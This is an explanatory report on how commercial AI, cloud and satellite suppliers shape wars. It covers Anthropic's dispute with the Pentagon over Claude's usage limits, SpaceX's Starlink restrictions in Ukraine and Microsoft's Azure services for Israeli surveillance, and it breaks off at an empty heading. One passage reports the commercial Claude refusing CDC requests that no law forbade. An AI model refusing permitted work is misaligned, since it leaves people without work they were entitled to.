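# Commercial AI Companies in Wartime: Usage Policies, Model Limits and Safety Obligations

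## What makes a commercial AI company part of a war?

Commercial AI companies sell computing power, data software, language models or internet connections to businesses and private individuals. Many also sell to armed forces, and soldiers and intelligence analysts have used their products during the fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. These companies, or suppliers, already have rules that their staff wrote mostly with civilian customers in mind. The rules include a list of forbidden uses, limits built into the product, and a procedure for deciding which products and customers are safe enough. Armies have their own rules and seldom welcome additional ones from a supplier.

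Opinio Juris' *Platforms on the Frontline* (2025) traces the partnership between technology companies and the military to American military spending on technology during the Cold War. Unlike a missile maker, which designs for soldiers, the San Francisco company Anthropic built its language model, Claude, for general use. A language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text, answers in text and, given access to other software, carries out tasks. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court issued the order in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War). The order is an unusually detailed public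 account of how a military comes to use a model, and neither side disputed most of the facts in it.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war in Gaza began in October 2023 with Hamas's attack on Israel, and a ceasefire took effect there two years later. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), Washington and Tehran agreed on a two-week ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in June, but fighting escalated again in July. The memorandum expired on 17 August with no permanent deal, according to Scripps News's *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). The war was still unresolved in late November, on its 270th day by the count in The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

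### Four kinds of supplier

A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out the computers in its data centres. Amazon and Google together serve Israel's government under a contract known as Project Nimbus. A data platform combines records from many sources in one view. Palantir builds such platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. A language model developer trains models, as Anthropic does with Claude. A connectivity provider supplies communications links. SpaceX let Ukraine use its Starlink satellites and then restricted access from the battlefield, as The Economist reported in *AI-wielding tech firms are giving a new shape to modern warfare* (2023).

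These four descriptions fit products better than companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced AI deals for its classified networks. Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) listed seven companies, the six in its headline and Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* added Oracle. Google and Microsoft both rent out computers and develop models. SpaceX, which operates satellites, was listed as an AI supplier. Nvidia, best known for its chips, fits none of the four descriptions well.

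### From the developer to the soldier

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS. Anthropic supplied Claude, and AWS supplied the computers and the service that ran it. Palantir, which already held government accreditation to handle secret information, built Claude into its own AI Platform. When an analyst asks a question in Palantir's software, the software sends the question and the relevant records to Claude, then displays the answer. Nobody at Anthropic takes part. Palantir can act as a prime contractor, a company that holds the main government contract and builds other firms' models into its system.

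A supplier can also sell directly. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company was also selling through a prime contractor at the time. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that the route matters because it determines what a supplier can insist on. A developer with its own contract negotiates with the Pentagon, while one that sells through a prime contractor relies on a separate commercial agreement with that contractor, which carries different rights and remedies. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, defended one wartime use of Claude by citing the terms of service in Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor.

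For a time, AI models reached the military's most sensitive systems only by this indirect route. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, and that it was there through Palantir. OpenAI, Google and xAI had models on unclassified systems, with their ordinary safeguards lifted. Palantir is also the main channel through which Anthropic's models reach Britain's Ministry of Defence, according to Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, so a dispute in Washington can cause problems for the British government.

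### Usage policy, model limits and internal safety review

A usage policy is a supplier's written list of what customers may and may not do with a product. The supplier writes it and can change it. Anthropic, for example, tells customers in its *Usage Policy* that it will revise the text as the technology and its risks change. Anthropic's Safeguards Team also monitors ordinary customers' use and can warn them or slow, suspend or end their access.

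Governments can get different terms. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations, but still excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The District Court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so it will learn of a breach only if somebody tells the company.

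Limits on the model's behaviour, by contrast, take effect at the moment of use. Some come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model until it declines certain requests. These responses are called refusals. Others are safeguards, separate software around the model that detects, records or blocks prohibited use. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals because they had the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers. The model declined their requests without a contract lawyer intervening, even though no law forbade them.

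Only the developer can change what Claude learned in training, which it does by training a replacement model, but the customer can test the model. Before a new Claude model is used in operations, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it on prompts that mimic real work and compare the results with earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The customer therefore knows more than the developer about how the model behaves in military use, although the tests only reveal its behaviour on the prompts they include.

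An internal safety review is a company's own procedure for judging a product, a deal or a customer, before or after a sale. The company's managers design the procedure and can change or drop it, and outsiders see only what the company publishes or a court case reveals. Anthropic's policy requires such a judgment in one case. The company may tailor its terms for a government if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards to be adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew on the same kind of judgment in emails to the Pentagon in the winter of 2025–26, which became public through the lawsuit. He wrote that Anthropic's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for lethal autonomous warfare.

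States also carry out reviews, but to determine whether they may lawfully use a new weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* cites their duty to do this under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and treats governance inside companies as a complement to that duty. A weapon can pass the state's review even if the supplier's engineers consider the model inside it too unreliable for the job.

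### Law, contract and promise

A supplier's obligations come from three places. One is law, which binds people whether or not they have signed anything. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two universities, explains that the law of armed conflict applies to armies and also to technology company employees whose acts are part of a conflict. Domestic law adds limits on surveillance. Some rules resemble law but are weaker. Rosen points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress.

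A usage policy has force only through a contract, which binds only the parties to it. Companies also make promises in published principles, interviews and blog posts, but a later management can usually abandon these with only some embarrassment. Outsiders often cannot tell such a promise from a contract term. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used social media to announce amendments to the company's Pentagon agreement. The full text was not public when Tillipman analysed it that month, so she worked from the passages the company had chosen to disclose.

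Suppose an army programmer, serving in a lawful war, uses the public version of Claude to write software that calculates where to aim an artillery gun. Armies may lawfully own such software, but Anthropic forbids customers from using its products for software that performs "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The programmer has broken no law but has breached the usage policy, and the likely penalty is a closed account.

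The same use would not breach the contract if the army had negotiated an exception for fire control, or if the contract had an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer use the product for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's policy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put this language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under such a clause, much depends on how good the law is. Officials hold that elected leaders and existing law should determine what an army may do. According to The Decoder's summary, Amodei replies that existing law has gaps and that a government could lawfully use commercially available data for mass surveillance.

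### What war changes

Some suppliers become part of a war when their facilities are attacked. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three AWS data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and the outages spread to banking and payments, as Jeremy Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). An analysis from Georgia Tech describes these strikes as the first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. On 31 March, Iranian state media named a dozen American companies as future targets, including Microsoft, Google, Palantir and Nvidia.

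Being on an enemy's list does not make a company a lawful target. Its staff and buildings are civilian, and the law protects them. According to Rodenhäuser and colleagues, property can lose that protection if a warring party uses it in a way that makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would give the other side a definite military advantage. A cloud host can thus become part of a war through what a customer runs on its machines. Hospitals and banks may be renting space on the same machines, and ICRC's *Life or Death* is devoted to this danger. Rodenhäuser and colleagues advise companies to separate military from civilian computing as far as they can.

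Mistakes can do more harm in war than in ordinary business. When Palantir announced the 2024 partnership, its chief technology officer said an American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours, and offered the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage". Language models make errors in military work too, and make more of them when they act with little supervision. An insurer can correct a mispriced policy the following month, but an army cannot undo a strike on the wrong building.

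War also leaves less time for decisions. In the January memorandum Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days, and Altman later called the deal "rushed". Secrecy then keeps most outsiders from finding the faults caused by haste. An essay on the site Lawfare argues that military AI is an abnormal technology because rivalry between states rewards early adoption, secrecy prevents outside scrutiny, and experiments often harm people other than those who run them.

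The customer is a government, which can end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to it. Under the usual American rules, a contractor that objects must generally keep working and seek money afterwards. The government also decides, at the time, what counts as lawful, and it can punish a company in ways no private buyer can. After Anthropic kept two of its restrictions, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A district court ruled this unlawful in August 2026, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a government victory on appeal a month later.

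Dependence worries both sides. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal will limit what a sovereign army can do. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning, based on the war in Ukraine, in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*. This risk is the Pentagon's best argument against suppliers' limits, because a commander cannot stop an operation to discuss terms of service.

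The risk depends on the product. SpaceX could restrict Starlink during a war because the signal ran through its own satellites. The District Court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model it has delivered to the Pentagon. Anthropic therefore has control over the next model but not the one in use. A supplier also may not be free to leave. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

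## What did suppliers control in Ukraine?

After the invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's government accepted almost any help that technology companies offered, much of it free and little of it under negotiated terms. *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024) quotes a deputy minister, Alex Bornyakov, as saying that at first "there was no process. There was chaos." Suppliers therefore kept considerable control over what they provided, where it worked and for how long. Of the companies described here, only SpaceX has acknowledged restricting how Ukrainian soldiers used its product.

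### Palantir, Clearview and the cloud companies

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv on 2 June 2022 and offered to open an office there and supply the company's software. Palantir did not charge Ukraine, although partner countries later contributed tens of millions of dollars towards its costs. By early 2024 more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using its products. Prosecutors used them to link alleged war crimes to evidence, and the economy ministry used them to decide where to clear mines first.

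The military use began with a tool called MetaConstellation, which assembles satellite images and other commercial data into a nearly live picture of an area. Palantir's software adds classified information from Ukraine and its allies, and AI models then suggest targets and ways to attack them. An officer passes the enemy's position to a commander or decides on a strike. (Palantir's Maven Smart System does similar work for the US military.)

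Karp told Bergengruen in 2024 that Palantir's software was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Some American officials doubted that such technology mattered so much. Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had complained in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much". In a May 2026 interview, UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, Karp said that Palantir had supplied parts of the targeting system and that Ukrainians had built a large part of it themselves. Palantir's true share remains uncertain, because Karp had a commercial reason to exaggerate in 2024 and a diplomatic reason to be modest when speaking to a Ukrainian state-backed outlet in 2026.

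Clearview AI, another American company, sells face recognition software that compares a photograph with a database of pictures the company has collected from websites and social networks. Ukrainian officials say 1,500 of their colleagues in 18 agencies had used it by early 2024 to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers. They also used it to identify dead soldiers, and in some cases told the families. Human rights groups and privacy advocates warned Bergengruen that unchecked access could lead to mass surveillance, and critics accuse Clearview of breaking European privacy law. Its chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, replied that people only really appreciate such a technology in a crisis. That argument supports using the tool in wartime but does not settle who would withdraw it from the 18 agencies after the war.

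Microsoft and Amazon mainly helped keep the Ukrainian state running. Shortly before the invasion, parliament changed a law that had kept government data on servers inside the country. Amazon then sent portable storage devices, and officials copied property and tax registers onto them for transfer to data centres abroad. Microsoft's security researchers found data-wiping software in Ukrainian networks hours before the first missiles and warned the government. Vadym Prystaiko, Ukraine's ambassador to Britain until 2023, later told Reuters that "the whole state was preserved", referring to cloud storage and the Starlink connections officials used to reach it. A government that moves its registers abroad depends heavily on its host, but these services protected records and networks and did not guide weapons, so the suppliers had less reason to object to how Ukraine used them.

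### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

On 26 February 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, on Twitter for Starlink terminals, which are dishes that exchange signals with satellites in low orbit. Musk replied ten hours later that the service was on. SpaceX divides its coverage into cells that it can switch off. It can also block individual terminals or disconnect those that move above a set speed. An engineer who volunteers in Ukraine told Euromaidan Press (*Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, 2026) that the company knows exactly where the terminals are.

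Elon Musk declined to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea in 2022 but did not switch off existing coverage there, according to Musk and his biographer, Walter Isaacson. The best-known report of a shutdown came from Isaacson's 2023 biography, which said Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, causing Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives to lose their connection on the way to the Russian fleet. Musk answered that Starlink had never been active there, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it to the port of Sevastopol. Isaacson then corrected his account, explaining that the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk declined to enable it because he feared a major war.

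The reason for the refusal is less clear. Snopes (2023) reports that Musk later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government permission. If so, he could not lawfully have agreed that night, whatever he thought about escalation. Snopes asked the US Treasury to confirm this but had received no reply by publication. Musk also said that Ukraine had not warned SpaceX of the attack in advance, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Joe Biden to turn the service on, but none came.

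The Kherson episode, if the reporting is correct, was more serious, because SpaceX withdrew a service that soldiers were already using. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during Ukraine's counteroffensive (republished in Insurance Journal, 2025). One dated the order to 30 September 2022, and the other two to around then. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops in Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

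SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but identified no error. Musk did not respond to Reuters, but in March 2025 he had written about shutting off Starlink in Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for an outage is strong, since several people who were near the front described one. Accounts of its length differ, with a signals specialist remembering several hours without service and a drone expert several days. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from the three unnamed sources, who believed that he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior American officials shared. Ukrainian officials had no notice and got few answers when they called the Pentagon.

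### The 2023 limits on drones

SpaceX first acknowledged restricting Starlink in February 2023. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said at a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukrainians had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement" (Breaking Defense, 2023). She said elsewhere that the company had taken steps to prevent such uses, including the control of drones, but did not describe those steps. She also expressed some sympathy for the Ukrainians because they were fighting for their country.

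Her argument deserves to be taken seriously. Offering civilians an internet connection does not commit a company to helping guide bombs, and Russia had already warned at the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". (A later section covers the legal basis for that threat.) But Ukraine could not easily separate communication from attack, because the connection soldiers used to talk to their commanders also carried the video drone operators used to find targets. Fortune (2023) noted that Ukraine had no viable alternative.

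The limits did not last, or SpaceX did not enforce them consistently. Fedorov said that same month that all terminals in Ukraine were working properly. By 2025 Ukrainian bomber and sea drones carried Starlink antennas, and Reuters could not establish whether this went against SpaceX's wishes. SpaceX can see where its terminals are, so it probably knew about the practice and tolerated it.

### Who paid

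SpaceX donated the first terminals. In October 2022 Musk complained that the company could not fund the service indefinitely, then wrote a day later that it would keep funding it. He put its spending on Ukraine at about $100 million by the end of that year. Other governments were already paying a growing share. Poland says it bought about 25,000 terminals, roughly half of Ukraine's total in 2025, and that it pays their subscriptions. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed its own agreement with SpaceX. Neither side disclosed the terms, but the research firm Quilty Space put the value at $537 million.

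The Belfer Center observed that SpaceX could present itself as a wartime hero while earning revenue and avoiding large, lasting bills. The arrangement put Ukraine at a disadvantage because its government often did not hold the contract for the service its soldiers relied on. Even when Ukraine asked to buy an extension of its Starlink service in August 2025, it had to do so through the US government. The State Department approved a possible sale worth up to $150 million, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Ukraine* (2025).

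### Cutting off Russian users

Russian troops used Starlink too, although SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia. Middlemen imported the terminals through third countries and registered them under other people's names, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Ukraine's security service, the SSU, described one case in which two recruits of Russian intelligence activated 76 terminals, using forged Ukrainian passports for some of them. By the end of 2025, Russian troops were attaching terminals to attack drones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Drones with a satellite link are hard to jam, and their operators can steer them in real time over long distances.

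In late January 2026 Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, and the two worked out a response within days. SpaceX first introduced a speed limit, which disconnected terminals on fast-moving drones. Ukraine's cabinet then ordered a "whitelist" that allowed only government-verified terminals to operate in the country. Soldiers submitted their terminals for verification through the military's DELTA software, civilians went to an administrative office, and SpaceX blocked all unverified terminals. DroneXL (2026) reports that enforcement began on 5 February and that a similar effort by the Pentagon and SpaceX in 2024 took months.

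The measure also affected Ukrainians. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners of blocked terminals to wait up to 48 hours after registering (*How to complete Starlink verification*), when power cuts had lengthened queues at government offices. Approved terminals also had a speed limit. A source in Ukraine's General Staff reported fewer Russian assaults in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also judged that the block was weakening Russian attacks on supply lines.

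This is the only Starlink restriction for which the decision is well documented. Ukraine's government asked for it, adopted it by a public resolution and chose which terminals to approve. SpaceX still had to agree, and it controlled the system that turned terminals on and off.

### Pressure from Washington

A supplier's own government can also impose a limit. In early March 2025, days after a public quarrel between Zelensky and President Donald Trump, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukraine's accounts on a commercial satellite image platform that the American company Maxar ran for a US intelligence agency. Maxar said that the government had made the decision. Ukraine used the platform under an American contract and had no agreement of its own. Access returned within about a week, after talks in Saudi Arabia. Software such as MetaConstellation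 depends on such images, so losing one supplier's product can make another's less useful.

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connection in flight, and unlike in the imagery case, there was no agreement on who had decided this. Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that SpaceX had stopped Starshield, its military-grade service, from working above 160 km/h. Ukraine received no warning and several missions failed, according to the Reuters report *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (The Straits Times, 2026). One Ukrainian corps saw the connection drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h, and the drones kept flying while their operators struggled to control them.

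Musk at first wrote that the US authorities own and control Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. Meduza's *Axios* (2026) reports that a senior administration official told the news site Axios that the White House had nothing to do with the disruption. Two American officials and a Western official then told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), and a senior official denied that Trump had requested it. On 20 October, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk.

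The motive is just as uncertain. Washington was pressing Kyiv at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. But Starlink does not work inside Russia, and the drones that hit refineries communicate by other means. A limit on Starshield therefore could not have stopped those attacks directly, though it could have served as leverage.

On 24 October Musk gave a different explanation, writing that Ukraine's military had broken the terms of the commercial Starlink service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed "that loophole" the week before. Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials disputed this. Musk's two explanations are compatible only if they concern different services, since a civilian usage policy would not obviously govern a system that the US military owns.

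The policy's wording also differs from Musk's description of it. He said the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use". According to the terms quoted by Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, the company did not design or intend Starlink for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Read literally, those terms would also rule out using Starlink on an interceptor drone that shoots down a Russian drone on its way to a city. Ukraine had been putting Starlink on weapons for years by then. When a supplier leaves a rule unenforced for so long and then invokes it in the middle of a war, the customer has little idea of what is allowed.

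The same day, Zelensky announced that both services were again running at the speeds Ukraine needed. He thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump, which suggests he thought political pressure had settled the matter.

### Reducing dependence

Foreign Minister Radoslaw Sikorski of Poland told Reuters in 2025 that a country at war wants backup systems in case one fails. Ukraine has looked for a second satellite network and has expressed interest in GOVSATCOM, a European Union project that pools member states' satellites for government use. SpaceX's closest commercial rival, the European network OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in mid-2025, when SpaceX had more than 7,900. A senior Ukrainian official said the alternatives take time and money.

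Ukraine has had more success at building its own military technology industry. In 2023 the government launched Brave1, a platform through which companies and private citizens propose equipment for the army. By early 2024 it had received more than 1,145 submissions, and hundreds of the products were being tested on the battlefield. Foreign companies also wanted to take part. An investor told Bergengruen that buyers at a European defence conference would not look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it.

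Established suppliers gained from the war even when they charged nothing. Ton-That said Ukrainian engineers had made Clearview's product "a lot better". Palantir says its models learn from each strike. Its work in Ukraine also improved its reputation, and in January 2024 Israel's defence ministry signed an agreement with the company for "war-related missions". Karp said Palantir can do things on the battlefield that it "could not do in a domestic context".

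Ukrainian officials realised that their battlefield data was valuable and became more selective about which companies they allowed near the front. In January 2026 Ukraine, Palantir and several defence institutions opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure computing environment in which Ukrainian companies train and test AI models on real combat data. The first aim is air defence. Officials want software that identifies every incoming aerial target, and to intercept at least 95% of them. Ukraine has also begun to share some of the data with allies.

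The Dataroom holds data that foreign suppliers and governments want, which gives Ukraine more bargaining power than it had in 2022. The Dataroom also gives Palantir, an American company, a role in handling that data. UNITED24 Media was enthusiastic about Palantir's role but acknowledged the concern that Ukraine must keep control of the data and of the technology that companies build with it.

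## What happened when Israel's use of American cloud services was questioned?

Israel paid for its cloud services, whereas Ukraine received much of its early technology free and under vague terms. Israeli officials had planned for a dispute with their suppliers years before the war in Gaza began. Microsoft sold to the Israeli military under its standard terms of service, and in September 2025 it switched off some of the services one unit was using. Google and Amazon sell through Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract that reportedly bars them from doing the same.

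The war strained the army's own servers, so it relied on outside suppliers, including all three companies. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's computing centre, gave a talk near Tel Aviv with the companies' logos on the screen behind her. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* describes her talk as the first public confirmation that the army was using civilian companies' cloud storage and AI in Gaza.

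### How much the military used

Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) used internal company data to measure this growth in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation from February 2025. They found that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024. The data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

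The 200-fold increase is hard to interpret without a starting figure, because a customer that had barely used AI before could increase its use that much with modest purchases. The storage figure is a very large absolute amount. The data also showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools, but such records do not show what the army was translating.

An Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems told the reporters that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages it had gathered through mass surveillance. He said he could search the resulting text for a term, or for people giving each other directions, and then check the results against the military's own AI systems to work out a location.

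OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. The military had bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, much as the Pentagon first got Claude through Palantir. Microsoft declined to comment. The Israeli military said its analysts and senior officers independently examine each target, and that AI tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". One intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but Mednick and colleagues do not identify the translation software.

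### Israel's own targeting systems

The Israeli military's best-known targeting systems are its own. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Gospel suggests buildings to strike, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts operators when a person flagged by Lavender returns to the family home. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

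The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises an account in which Lavender had at one point flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians and, according to one source, staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputes this description and says the systems assist analysts and do not replace human decisions.

The evidence connecting Lavender to American cloud services concerns the intelligence that officers used alongside it. Intercepted phone calls were reportedly among the factors in Lavender's scores, and Azure was one place where the military processed intercepted calls. The officer who spoke to the Associated Press said information moved in both directions between Azure and the in-house targeting systems. Lavender itself is not a Microsoft, Amazon or Google product, and these reports do not place it on the companies'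 servers.

There is similar testimony about Amazon. Data Center Dynamics, drawing on an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate used Amazon's cloud for mass surveillance and had moved there to handle its growing stores of data, including billions of audio files. On rare occasions the army used this data to confirm air strikes meant to kill particular people. The army kept more critical data on government systems.

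In one case described in an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the Israeli army had located a senior member of Hamas's military wing in a large building full of refugees and sick people, and an intelligence officer used Amazon's cloud to gather information on who was inside. The army called off the attack because it did not know exactly where in the building the Hamas member was and feared further damage to Israel's image.

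Commercial services therefore seem to have held and processed intelligence that officers used when choosing or checking targets. The testimony comes from unnamed officers, though several gave compatible accounts to different news organisations. The published reports do not trace any individual phone call from a commercial server, through Lavender, to a strike.

### Microsoft's first review

In May 2025, almost three months after the Associated Press report, Microsoft published an unsigned statement. Fortune reported that it appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft (2025) said it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services including translation. It also said it had given the government limited emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023,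 approving some requests and refusing others.

Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

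Microsoft also said in the statement that it does not know how customers use its software on their own machines, and that it could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. It added that armies typically use their own software, or that of defence companies, for surveillance and operations.

These warnings were fair, but they did not cover the problem that emerged three months later. It involved recordings on Microsoft's own servers in Europe, where the company could at least measure how much the customer was storing.

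### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of people it suspected. With Azure it could store those of millions, whether or not it suspected them of anything. Sources described the ambition as "a million calls an hour".

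The project began after the unit's commander at the time, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit, at times daily, on a separate, customised area of Azure. The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft was holding 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders could not tell how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

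Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Their claim is more direct than the Associated Press account of cross-checking, but it also rests on testimony. Sources also said the archive supported arrests in the West Bank, and one officer said the army finds "the excuse" in the archive when it lacks a good enough reason to arrest someone. Several others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

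Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians or collect their phone conversations. A spokesperson said that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. An intelligence source thought that executives at the Israeli subsidiary must have guessed what the services were being used for, because the unit had told them that it was out of storage space and that the files were audio. After publication, the Israeli military denied that it had ever worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud services.

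Israeli government lawyers had seen a risk that a European court might order a cloud company to restrict its services to Israel. In 2022 the Justice Ministry noted that France and Germany already required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Unit 8200 went ahead with the arrangement anyway.

### What Microsoft could examine

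On 15 August 2025 Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. Microsoft said a new report had raised "additional and precise allegations", and that its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Senior executives had begun to worry that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew from the first review, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

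The reviewers looked at Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the Israeli files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. Microsoft's records can show which services a customer bought, how much it stored and in which country, and what Microsoft's staff wrote about the work, but not whose voices are on a recording.

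The reviewers found evidence in these records for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft has a good reason for this restraint. If it opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an accusation, no hospital, bank or government could safely store records with it. But the restraint also means that Microsoft can prohibit mass surveillance but has no reliable way to discover it. In this case, it acted only after people with knowledge of the project had spoken to journalists.

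### What Microsoft switched off

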